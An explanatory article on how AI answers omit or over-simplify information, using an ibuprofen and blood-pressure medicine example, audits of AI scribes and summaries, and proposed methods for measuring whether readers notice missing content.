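# Noticing what an AI answer leaves out: how it can be measured, what suppresses it and what improves it

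## What does it mean to notice that an answer is incomplete?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can give answers that are false or incomplete. Every sentence in an incomplete answer may be true, yet the answer may lack a fact, a condition or a disagreement that would have changed what the reader did next. A reader who doubts a false statement can check it, but noticing a missing one requires some idea of what a fuller answer would contain. Few researchers have tested directly whether readers of AI text can do this, and neighbouring fields use words such as "omission" in their own senses, so the terms need defining first.

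### A constructed example

The following exchange is invented, but the medical information in it is real. A reader who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with them. The chatbot replies: "Ibuprofen is generally safe for most adults. Take one or two 200 mg tablets with food, up to three times a day, leaving at least four hours between doses, and never more than six tablets in 24 hours. Use the smallest dose that works, and see a doctor if the pain gets worse or does not go away."

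The dosing advice agrees with *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, a patient guide from the NHS, the British health service, which also states that most adults can take the drug. But the reply doesn't mention kidneys. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a type of painkiller that can injure the kidneys of people who take certain blood pressure medicines. The best-known case is a combination doctors call the "triple whammy": an NSAID, a diuretic (a "water pill"), and one of two common types of blood pressure tablet, either an ACE inhibitor (generic names ending in -pril) or an ARB (ending in -sartan).

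Medsafe's *NSAIDs and Acute Kidney Injury* (2013), an article from New Zealand's medicines regulator, explains the mechanism. Each of the kidney's filters has a small vessel bringing blood in and another taking it out. When blood flow is low, the kidney keeps up the pressure in the filter by widening the incoming vessel and narrowing the outgoing one. NSAIDs block the chemicals that widen the incoming vessel, while ACE inhibitors and ARBs prevent the outgoing one from narrowing. A diuretic can reduce the amount of fluid in the body, which is one cause of low blood flow. Someone taking an NSAID, a diuretic and either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB may therefore have low blood flow in the kidneys without either adjustment to keep up the pressure.

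The risk is modest. I.M. Matters (2013), a publication of the American College of Physicians, summarised a British study of 487,372 people who received blood pressure drugs between 1997 and 2008. Over an average of almost six years, 2,215 of them had a sudden kidney injury that led to hospital admission or dialysis, or about 7 for every 10,000 people each year. People taking the three drugs together had 1.31 times the rate of people taking the two blood pressure drugs without an NSAID. Medsafe reports that, in the same study, the ratio was 1.82 in the first 30 days of use. The researchers found no increase in the rate among people who combined an NSAID with only one of the blood pressure drugs.

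The US label for prescription ibuprofen, PD-Rx Pharmaceuticals' *IBUPROFEN Tablets, USP* (2025), lists people taking diuretics and ACE inhibitors among those at greatest risk of kidney trouble from the drug, along with the elderly and people whose kidneys already work poorly. The NHS asks patients on ramipril, a widely used ACE inhibitor, to tell their doctor if they take ibuprofen (*Taking ramipril with other medicines and herbal supplements*). The chatbot's reply also leaves out a second problem. According to bpacnz, a New Zealand publisher of guidance for prescribers, an NSAID weakens the blood-pressure-lowering effect of an ACE inhibitor, so the painkiller can partly undo the treatment the reader was asking about.

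### Omission, commission error and over-smoothing

An *omission* is something that a stated standard of completeness requires but the answer lacks. The kidney risk is an omission from the chatbot's reply by almost any standard for a question about blood pressure medicine. The definition requires a stated standard because every answer leaves out nearly everything, so without one anybody could call any answer incomplete.

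A *commission error* is a false, altered or invented statement in the answer. The reply contains none. It would contain one if it allowed 30 days of tablets without medical advice, because the NHS sets the limit at 10. An omission can be close to a commission error. If the reply had begun with "Yes", it would have claimed that ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure medicine, which is untrue for a reader on the three-drug combination. The actual reply never mentions blood pressure medicine, but a reader who asked about it will probably infer the "Yes". The false belief is the same in both cases, but a fact-checker could find a false sentence only in the version that says "Yes".

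*Over-smoothing* is the loss of conditions, uncertainty or disagreement, so that an answer reads as simpler or more settled than its basis. Suppose an answer shortens a source's "safe for short use if your kidneys are healthy" to "generally safe". The answer still addresses safety and invents nothing, but it drops two conditions. When an answer omits a whole topic, a reader running through a mental list may notice the gap, whereas an over-smoothed sentence makes the topic look covered.

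A cautious answer can also leave something out. "Never take ibuprofen with blood pressure medicine" would have some support, since *Pain Medicines and Kidney Disease*, from the American charity the National Kidney Foundation, advises people who take blood pressure medicines to avoid NSAIDs. But *NSAIDs and blood pressure medicines*, from the New Zealand charity Healthify, tells patients that NSAIDs may be less harmful to the kidneys alongside two types of blood pressure drug, beta blockers and calcium channel blockers, while still urging great care. The British study found no raised rate with two-drug combinations. These positions do not strictly contradict one another, since a charity may sensibly advise caution where a study has detected no increase. But an answer that gave only the strictest position as settled fact would leave out the other advice and the study's finding.

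Two established terms sound similar but mean something else. "Omission bias" is a moral preference for inaction, in which people judge harm done by acting more severely than equal harm allowed by doing nothing. An "omission error", in research on automation, is a person's failure to act on a problem because a machine gave no alert. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a small experiment that fits this pattern. On mammograms where an AI tool had missed the cancer, ten breast-screening specialists caught a median of 71% of cancers when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the tool. They were looking for tumours in a set of images chosen to include many such misses, so the result concerns the effect of a missing alert and does not measure whether people notice gaps in a written answer.

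### Complete by which standard?

At least three standards of completeness are in use, and people who disagree about whether an answer is complete have often picked different ones.

If the answer is a summary, the obvious standard is *the source*. An omission is then a point in the source that a fair summary would keep but the answer lacks. This is the easiest standard to apply because the two texts can be compared directly, though someone still has to decide which points are important enough to keep. For example, the full ibuprofen label covers heart attacks, stomach bleeding, asthma, skin reactions, pregnancy, meningitis and much more, and no usable summary would include all of it.

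Completeness can also be judged against *the question asked*. "Is ibuprofen safe with blood pressure medicine?" covers ACE inhibitors, ARBs, diuretics, beta blockers and calcium channel blockers, and the risk differs between them. An answer that covered only ACE inhibitors would be incomplete by this standard, even if it reproduced its source perfectly. The constructed reply is even less complete because it answers a question about ibuprofen in general.

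An answer can also be judged against *the decision the reader must make*, here whether to take a tablet tonight. What the answer needs to include depends on facts about the person that may not have come up in the conversation. The FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*, the American regulator's text for packets sold without prescription, carries a warning that stomach bleeding is more likely in people who are 60 or over or who take a blood thinner. An answer could leave this out with little risk to a 35-year-old on no other medicine. For a 70-year-old on a blood thinner, it could be the most important thing to know, even though the question would be worded identically.

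An answer can pass one of these standards and fail another. The British study could be summarized this way: "Adding an NSAID to one blood pressure drug did not raise the rate of sudden kidney injury; adding it to a diuretic plus an ACE inhibitor or ARB raised the rate by 31%." This is a faithful short account of the main findings in I.M. Matters. But someone who takes only lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, and has been vomiting since the morning would read the first half as permission to take an NSAID. That is dangerous because NSAIDs can cause sudden kidney injury in people who are dehydrated, and blood pressure medicines can make it harder for the kidneys to protect themselves in that state, as *Keeping Kidneys Safe*, a patient guide from the US government's kidney disease institute (NIDDK), warns.

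An answer can also be a poor summary of the study but still be useful to the person who asked. "Check with a pharmacist first, because ibuprofen with a water pill and a tablet ending in -pril or -sartan can injure the kidneys" gives no figures, omits the two-drug result, and doesn't mention beta blockers, which the question covered. It may well be enough for someone deciding whether to swallow a tablet, since it states the main danger and refers them to someone who can ask about the rest. It is also much shorter than the chatbot's reply. Brevity is not a defect in itself, and a long answer may go into detail about dosing intervals but omit the one fact that matters.

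The three standards also differ in what a reader needs to see the gap. Anyone can compare an answer with their own question, so even a reader without medical knowledge can see that the constructed reply never mentions blood pressure. To find what a summary omits, the reader needs the source, which most people asking a chatbot do not have open. A reader may be unable to see a gap relative to the decision if they do not know that kidneys are relevant to it.

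### Four things a reader may do

"Noticing" in ordinary speech covers several separate acts. A reader may *suspect* a gap because the reply feels thin or seems to have sidestepped the question. A reader may also *identify* the gap by naming what is missing, which in the example means thinking of the kidneys or of the weakened blood pressure treatment. A reader can suspect a gap from the text alone, but identifying it usually takes prior knowledge or a search.

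A reader who has identified the gap may then *judge* whether it matters, and reasonable people will differ. If we take the study's overall rate of 7 in 10,000 a year as a rough baseline, a ratio of 1.31 adds about two cases per 10,000 people a year, and Medsafe notes that kidney function recovers in most patients who stop the NSAID. Someone in their thirties with healthy kidneys and a single blood pressure drug might decide that the gap doesn't matter. The regulator's list of risk factors includes age over 65, existing kidney disease and loss of fluid, and a reader with two of these has good reason to take the gap seriously. Planning to take the NSAID for only a few days would be a poor reason to dismiss it, because the study found the highest ratio in the first month.

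Finally, the reader may *act*, by asking the chatbot a further question, searching elsewhere, consulting a pharmacist, or editing the text if it is meant for other people. Action does not always follow from the other three. A nurse who spots the missing kidney warning in a draft leaflet may be too busy to add it. A patient may also act without noticing anything. NIDDK advises people to ask how a medicine may affect their kidneys whenever they buy one over the counter, and anyone with that habit has some protection from the gap even if they thought the reply was excellent. A researcher who counts only follow-up questions will therefore miss some noticing and will count some habitual caution as noticing.

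### Noticing unasked and noticing when asked

*Spontaneous noticing* is realizing that something is missing without having been asked to look for gaps. *Prompted detection* is judging an answer incomplete after being asked whether anything is missing. For example, researchers could show the ibuprofen reply to two groups, asking one what they would do next and the other whether the reply leaves out anything important. The second group will reread the reply knowing that there may be a gap, and some will say "yes" because they think that is the expected answer. A fair test therefore also needs complete answers, so that researchers can tell whether people recognize incomplete answers or just tend to say that something is missing.

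Someone in the second group can also say "yes" and still miss the important omission. One person may say that the reply should have mentioned drowsiness, another that it should have given the price. Both responses count as prompted detection because the answer is incomplete, but neither person has identified the kidney risk. The difference between the detection and identification scores matters a great deal if the test is meant to show whether readers would be safer.

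People using a chatbot at home do not normally have a researcher asking them what is missing, so their protection depends more on spontaneous noticing. This is harder to observe, because a participant who says nothing about kidneys may have seen no gap, or may have seen it and judged it too small to mention. Researchers have to infer which from what people say while reading, what they ask next and what they change, but people can notice a gap without showing any of these signs.

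## What do AI answers leave out, and how often?

Researchers have counted omissions most carefully in medicine, in the clinical notes that AI scribes draft from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. These notes are summaries rather than answers to questions, but auditors can find what they leave out by comparing them with a recording or transcript. Because the auditors were looking for errors, their counts show how many gaps there were but not whether an ordinary reader would have noticed them.

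### Clinical notes

Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, ran the same eight recorded consultations through seven commercial scribes between August 2024 and January 2025. Actors played doctor and patient from clinician-verified briefs on complaints such as headaches, a rash and memory loss. The researchers compared each note with a human-checked transcript and counted an omission whenever a clinical detail came up in the consultation but not in the note. Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors, compared with 8.3% for factual inaccuracies, such as recording a year of symptoms as a week, and 7.8% for statements with no basis in the recording. The median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one to six across the products.

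Four doctors then rated each error for severity from 1 to 5. Only 5.3% of omissions had an average rating of 4 or more, the level at which an error could delay a diagnosis or affect treatment, compared with 18.8% of invented statements and 17.6% of factual inaccuracies. But omissions were so numerous that they still made up 60% of the errors at that level, so a doctor who checked these notes only for false statements would have missed most of the serious errors.

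The scribes most often left out psychosocial context (stress at work, a patient's fear of dementia or cancer), normal findings, and symptoms the patient had reported. Normal findings matter because if a note doesn't mention chest pain, the next doctor can't tell whether the patient denied having any or nobody asked.

Longer notes were not reliably more complete. Draper and colleagues found no significant link between a note's length and its number of errors, and most products seemed to keep notes to a fixed length whatever the consultation contained. A headache consultation of about five minutes and a diarrhoea consultation of about eleven produced notes of similar length. The number of errors depended more on the type of case, with a median of none in the headache notes and five in the rash notes. The doctor gave a clear diagnosis and plan for the headache, whereas the rash needed further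 tests. Scribes may do worst when the diagnosis or plan is still uncertain, but eight scenarios are too few to establish a pattern.

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) also found that omissions were the most common error, though by a less consistent margin. Medical residents read aloud from scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits while one of two commercial AI scribes recorded them. The resulting 44 draft notes contained 127 errors, split almost evenly between the two products. Omissions were 83% of the errors for the first product (2.5 per note) and 54% for the second (1.5 per note). The second product's share was lower because it included more irrelevant or misplaced text. The study counted only omissions of "key information", such as which ear the doctor had examined, which is a narrower definition than the primary-care audit used.

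*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied notes from real visits. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used one commercial AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes, and they rated 356 of them. The doctors reported that 64 of the rated notes (18%) lacked something they would have included if they had written the note themselves. They reported invented information in 41 notes (11.5%), and in 33 (9.3%) they found something from the conversation that the scribe had included by accident or attributed to the wrong person. They gave 28 of the 64 omissions the lowest rating for potential harm and seven one of the two highest. One omission rated at the top of the scale was a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

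### Why the rates differ

The scribe at Davis may have been better than the seven in the primary-care audit, but differences in method could also explain the contrast.

One difference was the standard used to judge omissions. Doctors leave out much of a conversation when they write their own notes. If a patient mentions stress at work and the doctor wouldn't have written it down, its absence counts as an omission when judged against a transcript but not against the doctor's own note.

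Another difference is that Draper and colleagues had a transcript, while the Davis doctors relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit. A doctor who had forgotten a detail could not report it missing, so the share of notes with a gap may well be higher than the 18% in which doctors reported one.

The two studies also treated minor omissions differently. Taylor and colleagues grouped omissions that posed negligible risk with notes that had no omission, so the 64 excludes them. The primary-care audit counted every error, including any that the doctors rated as irrelevant.

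Some audits don't yield a rate. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected comments from ten doctors at the University of California, San Diego who were trying a tool that summarises a patient's existing records. The doctors commented on 147 summaries in August and September 2024. They mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. But they wrote down whatever they noticed, and some may have missed gaps that a systematic check would have found.

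The same comments show that the tool omitted information both when records were too long for it and when it had the information. It used OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-4, which had a limit of 8,192 tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) for the records and the summary together. Long records didn't fit, and 27 comments concerned such technical limits. In one case, the summary covered only two notes. Other summaries left out information from notes they did cover, including one that didn't mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant. Newer models accept far longer texts, which should reduce the first problem but won't necessarily solve the second.

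Kahl and colleagues also cite two other audits with very different results. In one, 47% of 100 emergency department summaries omitted clinically relevant information. In the other, which covered 450 clinical notes, the omission rate was 3.45%. Most of this difference could come from whether the audits counted omitted points or notes with at least one omission. Suppose a tool randomly drops 3.45% of the points it should record, and each note should contain 20 points. About half of the notes would then be missing at least one.

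Researchers tested the scribes and the San Diego tool in January 2025 or earlier. Biro points out that the models behind commercial scribes are often proprietary and change frequently. The rates may therefore not hold for the versions doctors use now.

### Answers to questions

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, studied a situation closer to that of someone reading a chatbot's answer. They asked scientists to question an AI system about the scientists' own papers, so each judge knew what a full answer would contain. Two researchers wrote the first 68 questions, and the team sorted their criticisms of the answers into 20 types of error. Ten other scientists then asked 12 questions each. The system gave passages from the papers to Mixtral-8x7B, an open model small enough to run on a laboratory's own computers. Larger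 commercial models may well do better.

The list separates major omissions from missing detail. Major omissions include overlooking a whole section or paper, missing the main point, giving half a definition, leaving out important references, and skipping events in a timeline. The system also sometimes failed to connect a table or figure with the text that explained it. Eight of the ten scientists found answers that missed the main point, and eight found answers that had the right general idea but lacked specifics.

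The missing details could matter a great deal. One question was about how a team had measured its microphones' performance before using them in the field. The answer correctly named all four measurements: sensitivity, frequency response, distortion and background noise. But it left out the frequency and sound level used to calibrate sensitivity, the equipment used to measure frequency response, and the conditions of the noise test. The results depend on these details, so a reader could not interpret them properly from the answer alone. Martin-Boyle and colleagues argue that such gaps can do as much harm as major ones because the answer appears to be "sufficiently informative". This is the judgement of experts who knew the papers, and they did not test it on readers unfamiliar with them.

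Some answers were incomplete in ways that the list classifies as other errors. One scientist asked how diffractive optics, components that steer light by diffraction, are made. The system described their properties and uses. The scientist found nothing false in the reply, but it didn't say how the components are made. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this "question redirection" and count it separately from incomplete answers. In another case, the system stated that a paper didn't give specific numerical results, though they were in a table on page 8. This false statement is an error of commission, but it also hides an omission because it leads readers to think there is nothing more to find.

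Incomplete answers made up 44% of the errors on questions about procedures, such as the order of steps in an experiment, and 26% on questions about comparing or improving methods. Only nine of the 188 questions were about procedures, so the 44% figure is uncertain. Both figures are shares of errors rather than of all answers, so they can't be compared with the 18% from Davis.

### Over-smoothed summaries of research

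AI scribes can leave out a condition as well as a whole fact. One mistake that Taylor and colleagues list is an instruction to take a medicine "for one month" when the doctor had made continuing it conditional. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured this kind of loss in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles.

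They checked whether each summary turned a finding about particular participants into a claim about a whole category of people, moved a result from the past tense into the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. One abstract concluded that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index.

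In March 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee had the newest models in the study summarise 100 medical abstracts. The table gives the share of summaries that made a broader claim that was not in the abstract.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested |
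| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Twenty of the 100 abstracts already contained a broad claim, and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the other 80. Changes in the opposite direction were rare, at 2 to 5% with the simple request. Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model tested with both requests except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may make them more likely, but they did not test that explanation. Lowering the "temperature", which controls how random the output is, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but many chatbots don't let users change it.

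The researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a summary containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. This comparison included GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, but no Claude or LLaMA models.

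Journalists can oversimplify too. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than experts to oversimplify. But the comparison with experts used 600 model-written summaries, none of them by Llama.

These percentages overstate how often a summary would mislead someone. One summary counted as too broad because it changed the finding that coffee "did not result in" more extra heartbeats to say that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Many readers would consider that difference unimportant. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether claims went beyond the source, not whether the broader claims were justified. Whether a broad claim misleads also depends on the reader. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli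 and colleagues, 2025) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently.

### News and newer models

Missing context is a recognised problem in AI answers about the news, but it is hard to find a usable figure for how often it occurs. According to CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), a 2025 toolkit from the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, lists it among the common ways AI systems misrepresent reporting. Peters and Chin-Yee cite misrepresentation rates in news summaries ranging from 15% for GPT models to 34% for Gemini, but these figures don't count missing context separately.

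News answers can also be incomplete because the system never had the material, much as the San Diego tool couldn't fit long records. CJR describes research by Marianne Aubin Le Quéré on places with little local journalism. Google's summaries were shorter and less specific for questions about these places, such as one on crime in a particular county. Many publishers have also tried to block AI companies from collecting their articles. A system could therefore omit what a local reporter had found even if it perfectly summarised everything available to it.

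A recent paper may test older models. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) reports a substantial gap between summaries by experts and by three models, but the models' summaries date from early 2025. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) is a more recent test, covering 1,800 summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The most common failure for all three was making unsupported claims, an error of commission rather than omission.

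This appears to contradict the audits of clinical notes, in which omissions were far more common. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Williams used a separate model to estimate whether one text follows from another, a method suited to finding statements that the trial record doesn't support. A summary that never mentions a trial's side effects can score well on this test if everything it does mention is in the record.

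## How can noticing be measured?

To test whether ordinary readers notice gaps, researchers must know beforehand which answers are incomplete. They can do this with *planted omissions*, which are gaps they deliberately create in some answers while leaving others complete. Studies of clinical notes, medical chatbots and perception already provide most of what such a test needs.

### Listing what a complete answer contains

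Researchers start by choosing a standard. For the ibuprofen question, they might choose the reader's decision as the standard and list the facts that someone on blood pressure tablets needs before taking a painkiller. The list has to be specific so that markers agree. Two markers could disagree about whether "ibuprofen can affect the kidneys" covers the danger, but rarely about whether an answer names the three-drug combination.

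An expert's answer is an unreliable substitute for the list as an answer key. When Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) set out to build clinical notes with known gaps for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, they compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered, with an average of 10.7 such differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

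The team therefore drew up its lists from the transcripts. A model extracted the facts, three model "critics" checked the result, and the team used the corrected list to repair the clinician's note, which became the complete version. The team tested the extraction on consultations it had written itself and already had fact lists for. In the runs that passed the critics' check, the extraction recovered 646 of 650 facts. The extracted lists were still slightly longer than the human-written ones, so a doctor could be satisfied with a note that fails this standard.

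Researchers also need to grade the facts by importance, because overlooking a trivial gap does no harm. But graders can disagree. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the same details without guidance, their agreement was 0.177 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written grading rules, agreement reached 0.662, though this figure came from a different pair of models and a different set of facts, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement. An outside clinician who applied the same rules to 12 findings matched the existing grade on nine and was one grade away on the other three.

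### Ready-made lists for health questions

A health question put to a chatbot has no transcript to compare with, so someone has to decide what the answer should include. For OpenAI's HealthBench, a test set of 5,000 health conversations, physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used HealthBench to test their own company's medical assistant, and they explain the scoring in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. Each criterion belongs to one of five categories, including completeness, which covers whether the response includes all essential and relevant information. A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The grader adds up the points for every criterion the response meets, divides by the total positive points available, and treats anything below zero as zero.

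In one of their examples, a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia whose blood pressure is falling because of a joint bleed that won't stop. The assistant's response earned 7 points for mentioning fluids. It earned none of the 10 points for an immediate instruction to call for help and none of the 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, and it lost 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency care. The total was −3 out of a possible 25, which is scored as zero. The missing call for help counted twice, and the points for fluids could not offset it.

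The successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses it among other tests, reports a length-adjusted score because longer responses can influence automated grading. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. On its main measure, a response that meets fewer than ten criteria gets no credit. Zheng and colleagues chose a threshold because an average can reward an answer that collects scattered points but omits a safety check. An answer could still pass by meeting 12 criteria while missing the vital one, and they acknowledge that equal weights do not reflect how serious an error is. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, addresses this by deducting five points for a safety failure and one for a formatting failure.

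These tests score answers and don't measure what readers notice. But their lists of criteria are useful for studying noticing, because researchers can pick a high-value criterion and remove the passage that meets it.

Expert lists contain mistakes too. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines, mostly using a language model, with manual checks. After excluding 150 non-clinical criteria, it found that the guidelines supported 881 (89%) of the remaining 985, did not mention 67 and contradicted 28. A criterion that the guidelines don't mention may still be right. But a reader who doesn't notice that an answer omits one of the 28 may know more than the person who wrote the list. Lists written by models are likely to be worse. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026),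 a survey of such tests, one study found that replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised the accuracy of automated graders by about 27%.

### When experts leave out the same thing

A harder problem arises when competent professionals routinely omit something on the list. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians each wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases without help, then wrote them again by editing drafts from a small language model. An audit found omissions in six of the 50 drafts. For each of those six cases, the researchers checked whether the physicians' six unaided notes included the missing item. It was also missing from 21 of these 36 notes (58%).

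Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the items were not critical to safety. They may be right, but the count alone isn't enough to show it. The physicians spent a median of about 70 seconds on each unaided note, and people in a hurry may all skip the same important thing. In the other 15 notes, a physician had thought the item worth recording. Whether its absence counts as an omission depends on the standard, which could be what the patient's record contains, what physicians usually write, or what the next doctor needs.

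The audit is also limited as a measure of noticing. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and five of the six physicians removed this invention while editing. But the researchers compared the omissions only with the unaided notes, so the results don't show whether anyone restored a missing item.

Physicians also score low on larger tests of health advice. Zheng and colleagues had physicians at leading Chinese hospitals answer 285 of the study's cases, and a separate group of physicians marked the answers. The average answer met 10.19 of the 30 criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0. The article also notes that OpenAI built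 the test and ran its own models on it.

Doctors may leave out a lot that patients need, or the lists may include a lot that a good short answer can do without. There is some evidence for each view. The experts who answered the questions in *WHBench* wrote 94 words on average, too few to cover 30 points, while a typical model wrote 200 to 500. But OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians who compared answers directly, on qualities that included completeness, preferred those of the company's GPT-5.5 Instant to those of other physicians.

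One way to avoid unrealistic lists is to learn from what clinicians write. Lin and Welch (*OmitEHR*, 2026) trained a system to predict which sentences in a patient's record matter, using summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. But if clinicians habitually leave out a patient's fear of dementia, a system trained on their summaries will predict that sentences about that fear don't matter.

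A test of noticing can avoid much of this disagreement because it needs only one or two gaps per answer. Researchers can ask several experts independently whether each fact would change what the reader should do, and omit only facts that most of them say would. They can analyse disputed facts separately, without counting a reader who ignores them as having failed.

### Making versions that differ only in the gap

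Each question needs a complete answer and an incomplete one that are otherwise as alike as possible. Deleting a sentence often isn't enough to remove a fact. Of the 1,791 facts Fox and colleagues found in their complete notes, 32% appeared in more than one place, and 44% of their attempts to fully remove a fact failed a later check. In the ibuprofen answer, researchers might delete a warning about kidneys but leave a closing line telling readers to mention any kidney trouble to their pharmacist.

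Deletion also shortens the text and may leave an abrupt join, so readers could flag the incomplete version because it is short or clumsy. To prevent this, researchers can write two sentences of equal length for each answer, one about the kidney risk and one about something true but unimportant, such as how to store the tablets. They can then make four versions of the answer: one with both sentences, one with only the kidney sentence, one with only the storage sentence, and one with neither.

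The version with only the kidney sentence is as long as the version with only the storage sentence, so if readers flag the storage version more often, the missing kidney risk is probably the reason. Comparing answers with and without the storage sentence shows how much length alone affects suspicion. To check that the versions are equally polished, a separate group that hasn't been told about gaps can rate how easily each one reads.

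Each reader should see only one version of the answer to any question. Someone who has seen the complete answer can find the gap in the incomplete one by comparison, which a person using a chatbot at home can't do. When they test AI systems as judges of clinical notes, Fox and colleagues therefore measure separately how often a judge scores an incomplete note below its complete version and how often it flags an incomplete note shown alone. They treat the first result as an upper limit on what a judge can do, because in practice nobody has the complete version.

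Seeing a complete answer to one question can change how people judge the answer to the next. Neuroscience News describes experiments in which children rated how helpful a teacher was to the puppet Elmo. The teacher gave information that was either complete or true but incomplete. Four- and five-year-olds who saw the incomplete teacher first did not distinguish between the two. Hyowon Gweon, who led the research, suggested that young children may not think of helpfulness as being informative until they have seen a clear example of it. Adults have had more practice, but a complete answer early in a test could still show them what to expect. Researchers can vary the order between readers and separately analyse the first answer each person sees. With four questions and four kinds of answer, every reader can see each kind once, and different groups can receive different pairings so that no kind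 appears only with easy questions.

### What to ask the reader

The least leading method is to ask nothing about the answer and watch what people do next. Researchers give people a task, such as deciding whether to take the tablet tonight, and record their follow-up questions and searches. A search for "ibuprofen lisinopril kidneys" is good evidence that someone has thought of the missing risk, but a search for "ibuprofen" alone is weak evidence because some people look up every medicine. If people given the incomplete answer search more than those given the complete one, the omission probably caused the difference.

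Gweon and Asaba (2018) describe earlier research that found an effect of this kind in children, who by age six adjusted how they explored to compensate for incomplete teaching. Guessing games work similarly, because a player who doesn't allow for withheld evidence will guess wrong in a predictable direction. These methods don't detect readers who notice a gap but do nothing about it.

Researchers can identify some of those readers through free comments, by asking people to think aloud as they read or to say afterwards what they thought of the answer. The request doesn't mention completeness, so a reader who remarks on missing side effects noticed the omission without being prompted. But people may talk about tone or layout and never mention a gap they noticed.

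Asking "Is anything missing?" gets a response from everyone but strongly hints that they should look for gaps. A rating scale for completeness also directs attention to gaps, though researchers can weaken the hint by placing the scale among others for clarity and tone. Ratings are easy to collect, but they don't show what the rater thought was missing, and they vary from person to person. In the Seoul study, three senior emergency physicians rated each note's completeness from 1 to 5, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

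A checklist is the most leading method. Asking "Does the answer mention the kidneys?" reveals the missing fact and tests only whether readers can look for it in the text. This is a poor measure of noticing but a useful control, because someone who gets it wrong may not have read the answer. A more general checklist can still help experts. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had their ten scientists judge the AI system's answers first unaided and then with the list of error types. Unaided, the scientists found inaccurate and incomplete answers. The list appeared to help them find problems they had overlooked, especially subtle fabrications and faulty citations, although rereading the answers may also have helped.

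Asking readers about gaps may lead them to accept weaker evidence before calling an answer incomplete, and will probably make them just as suspicious of the next one. The researchers are then partly measuring vigilance that their own question created. Fox and colleagues saw a large effect of this sort in an AI judge. When its instructions mentioned only whether the note was supported by the transcript, it flagged 9.6% of notes with omissions and 8.9% of complete ones. When the instructions also mentioned missing information, those figures rose to 40.3% and 31.8%. People may respond differently, but reporting only the rise from 9.6% to 40.3% would greatly overstate the improvement in detecting omissions.

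Prompted tests are still worth running because they show what readers are capable of. In *Realizing that you don't understand*, Markman (1979) studied children who failed to notice that a text contradicted itself. They remembered the statements and had the logical ability to see the conflict, so she concluded that children in the third to sixth grades do not spontaneously make checks they are able to make. Omissions are different because the missing information isn't on the page, but comparing prompted and unprompted tests would similarly show whether readers miss gaps because they lack the knowledge or because they don't think to look.

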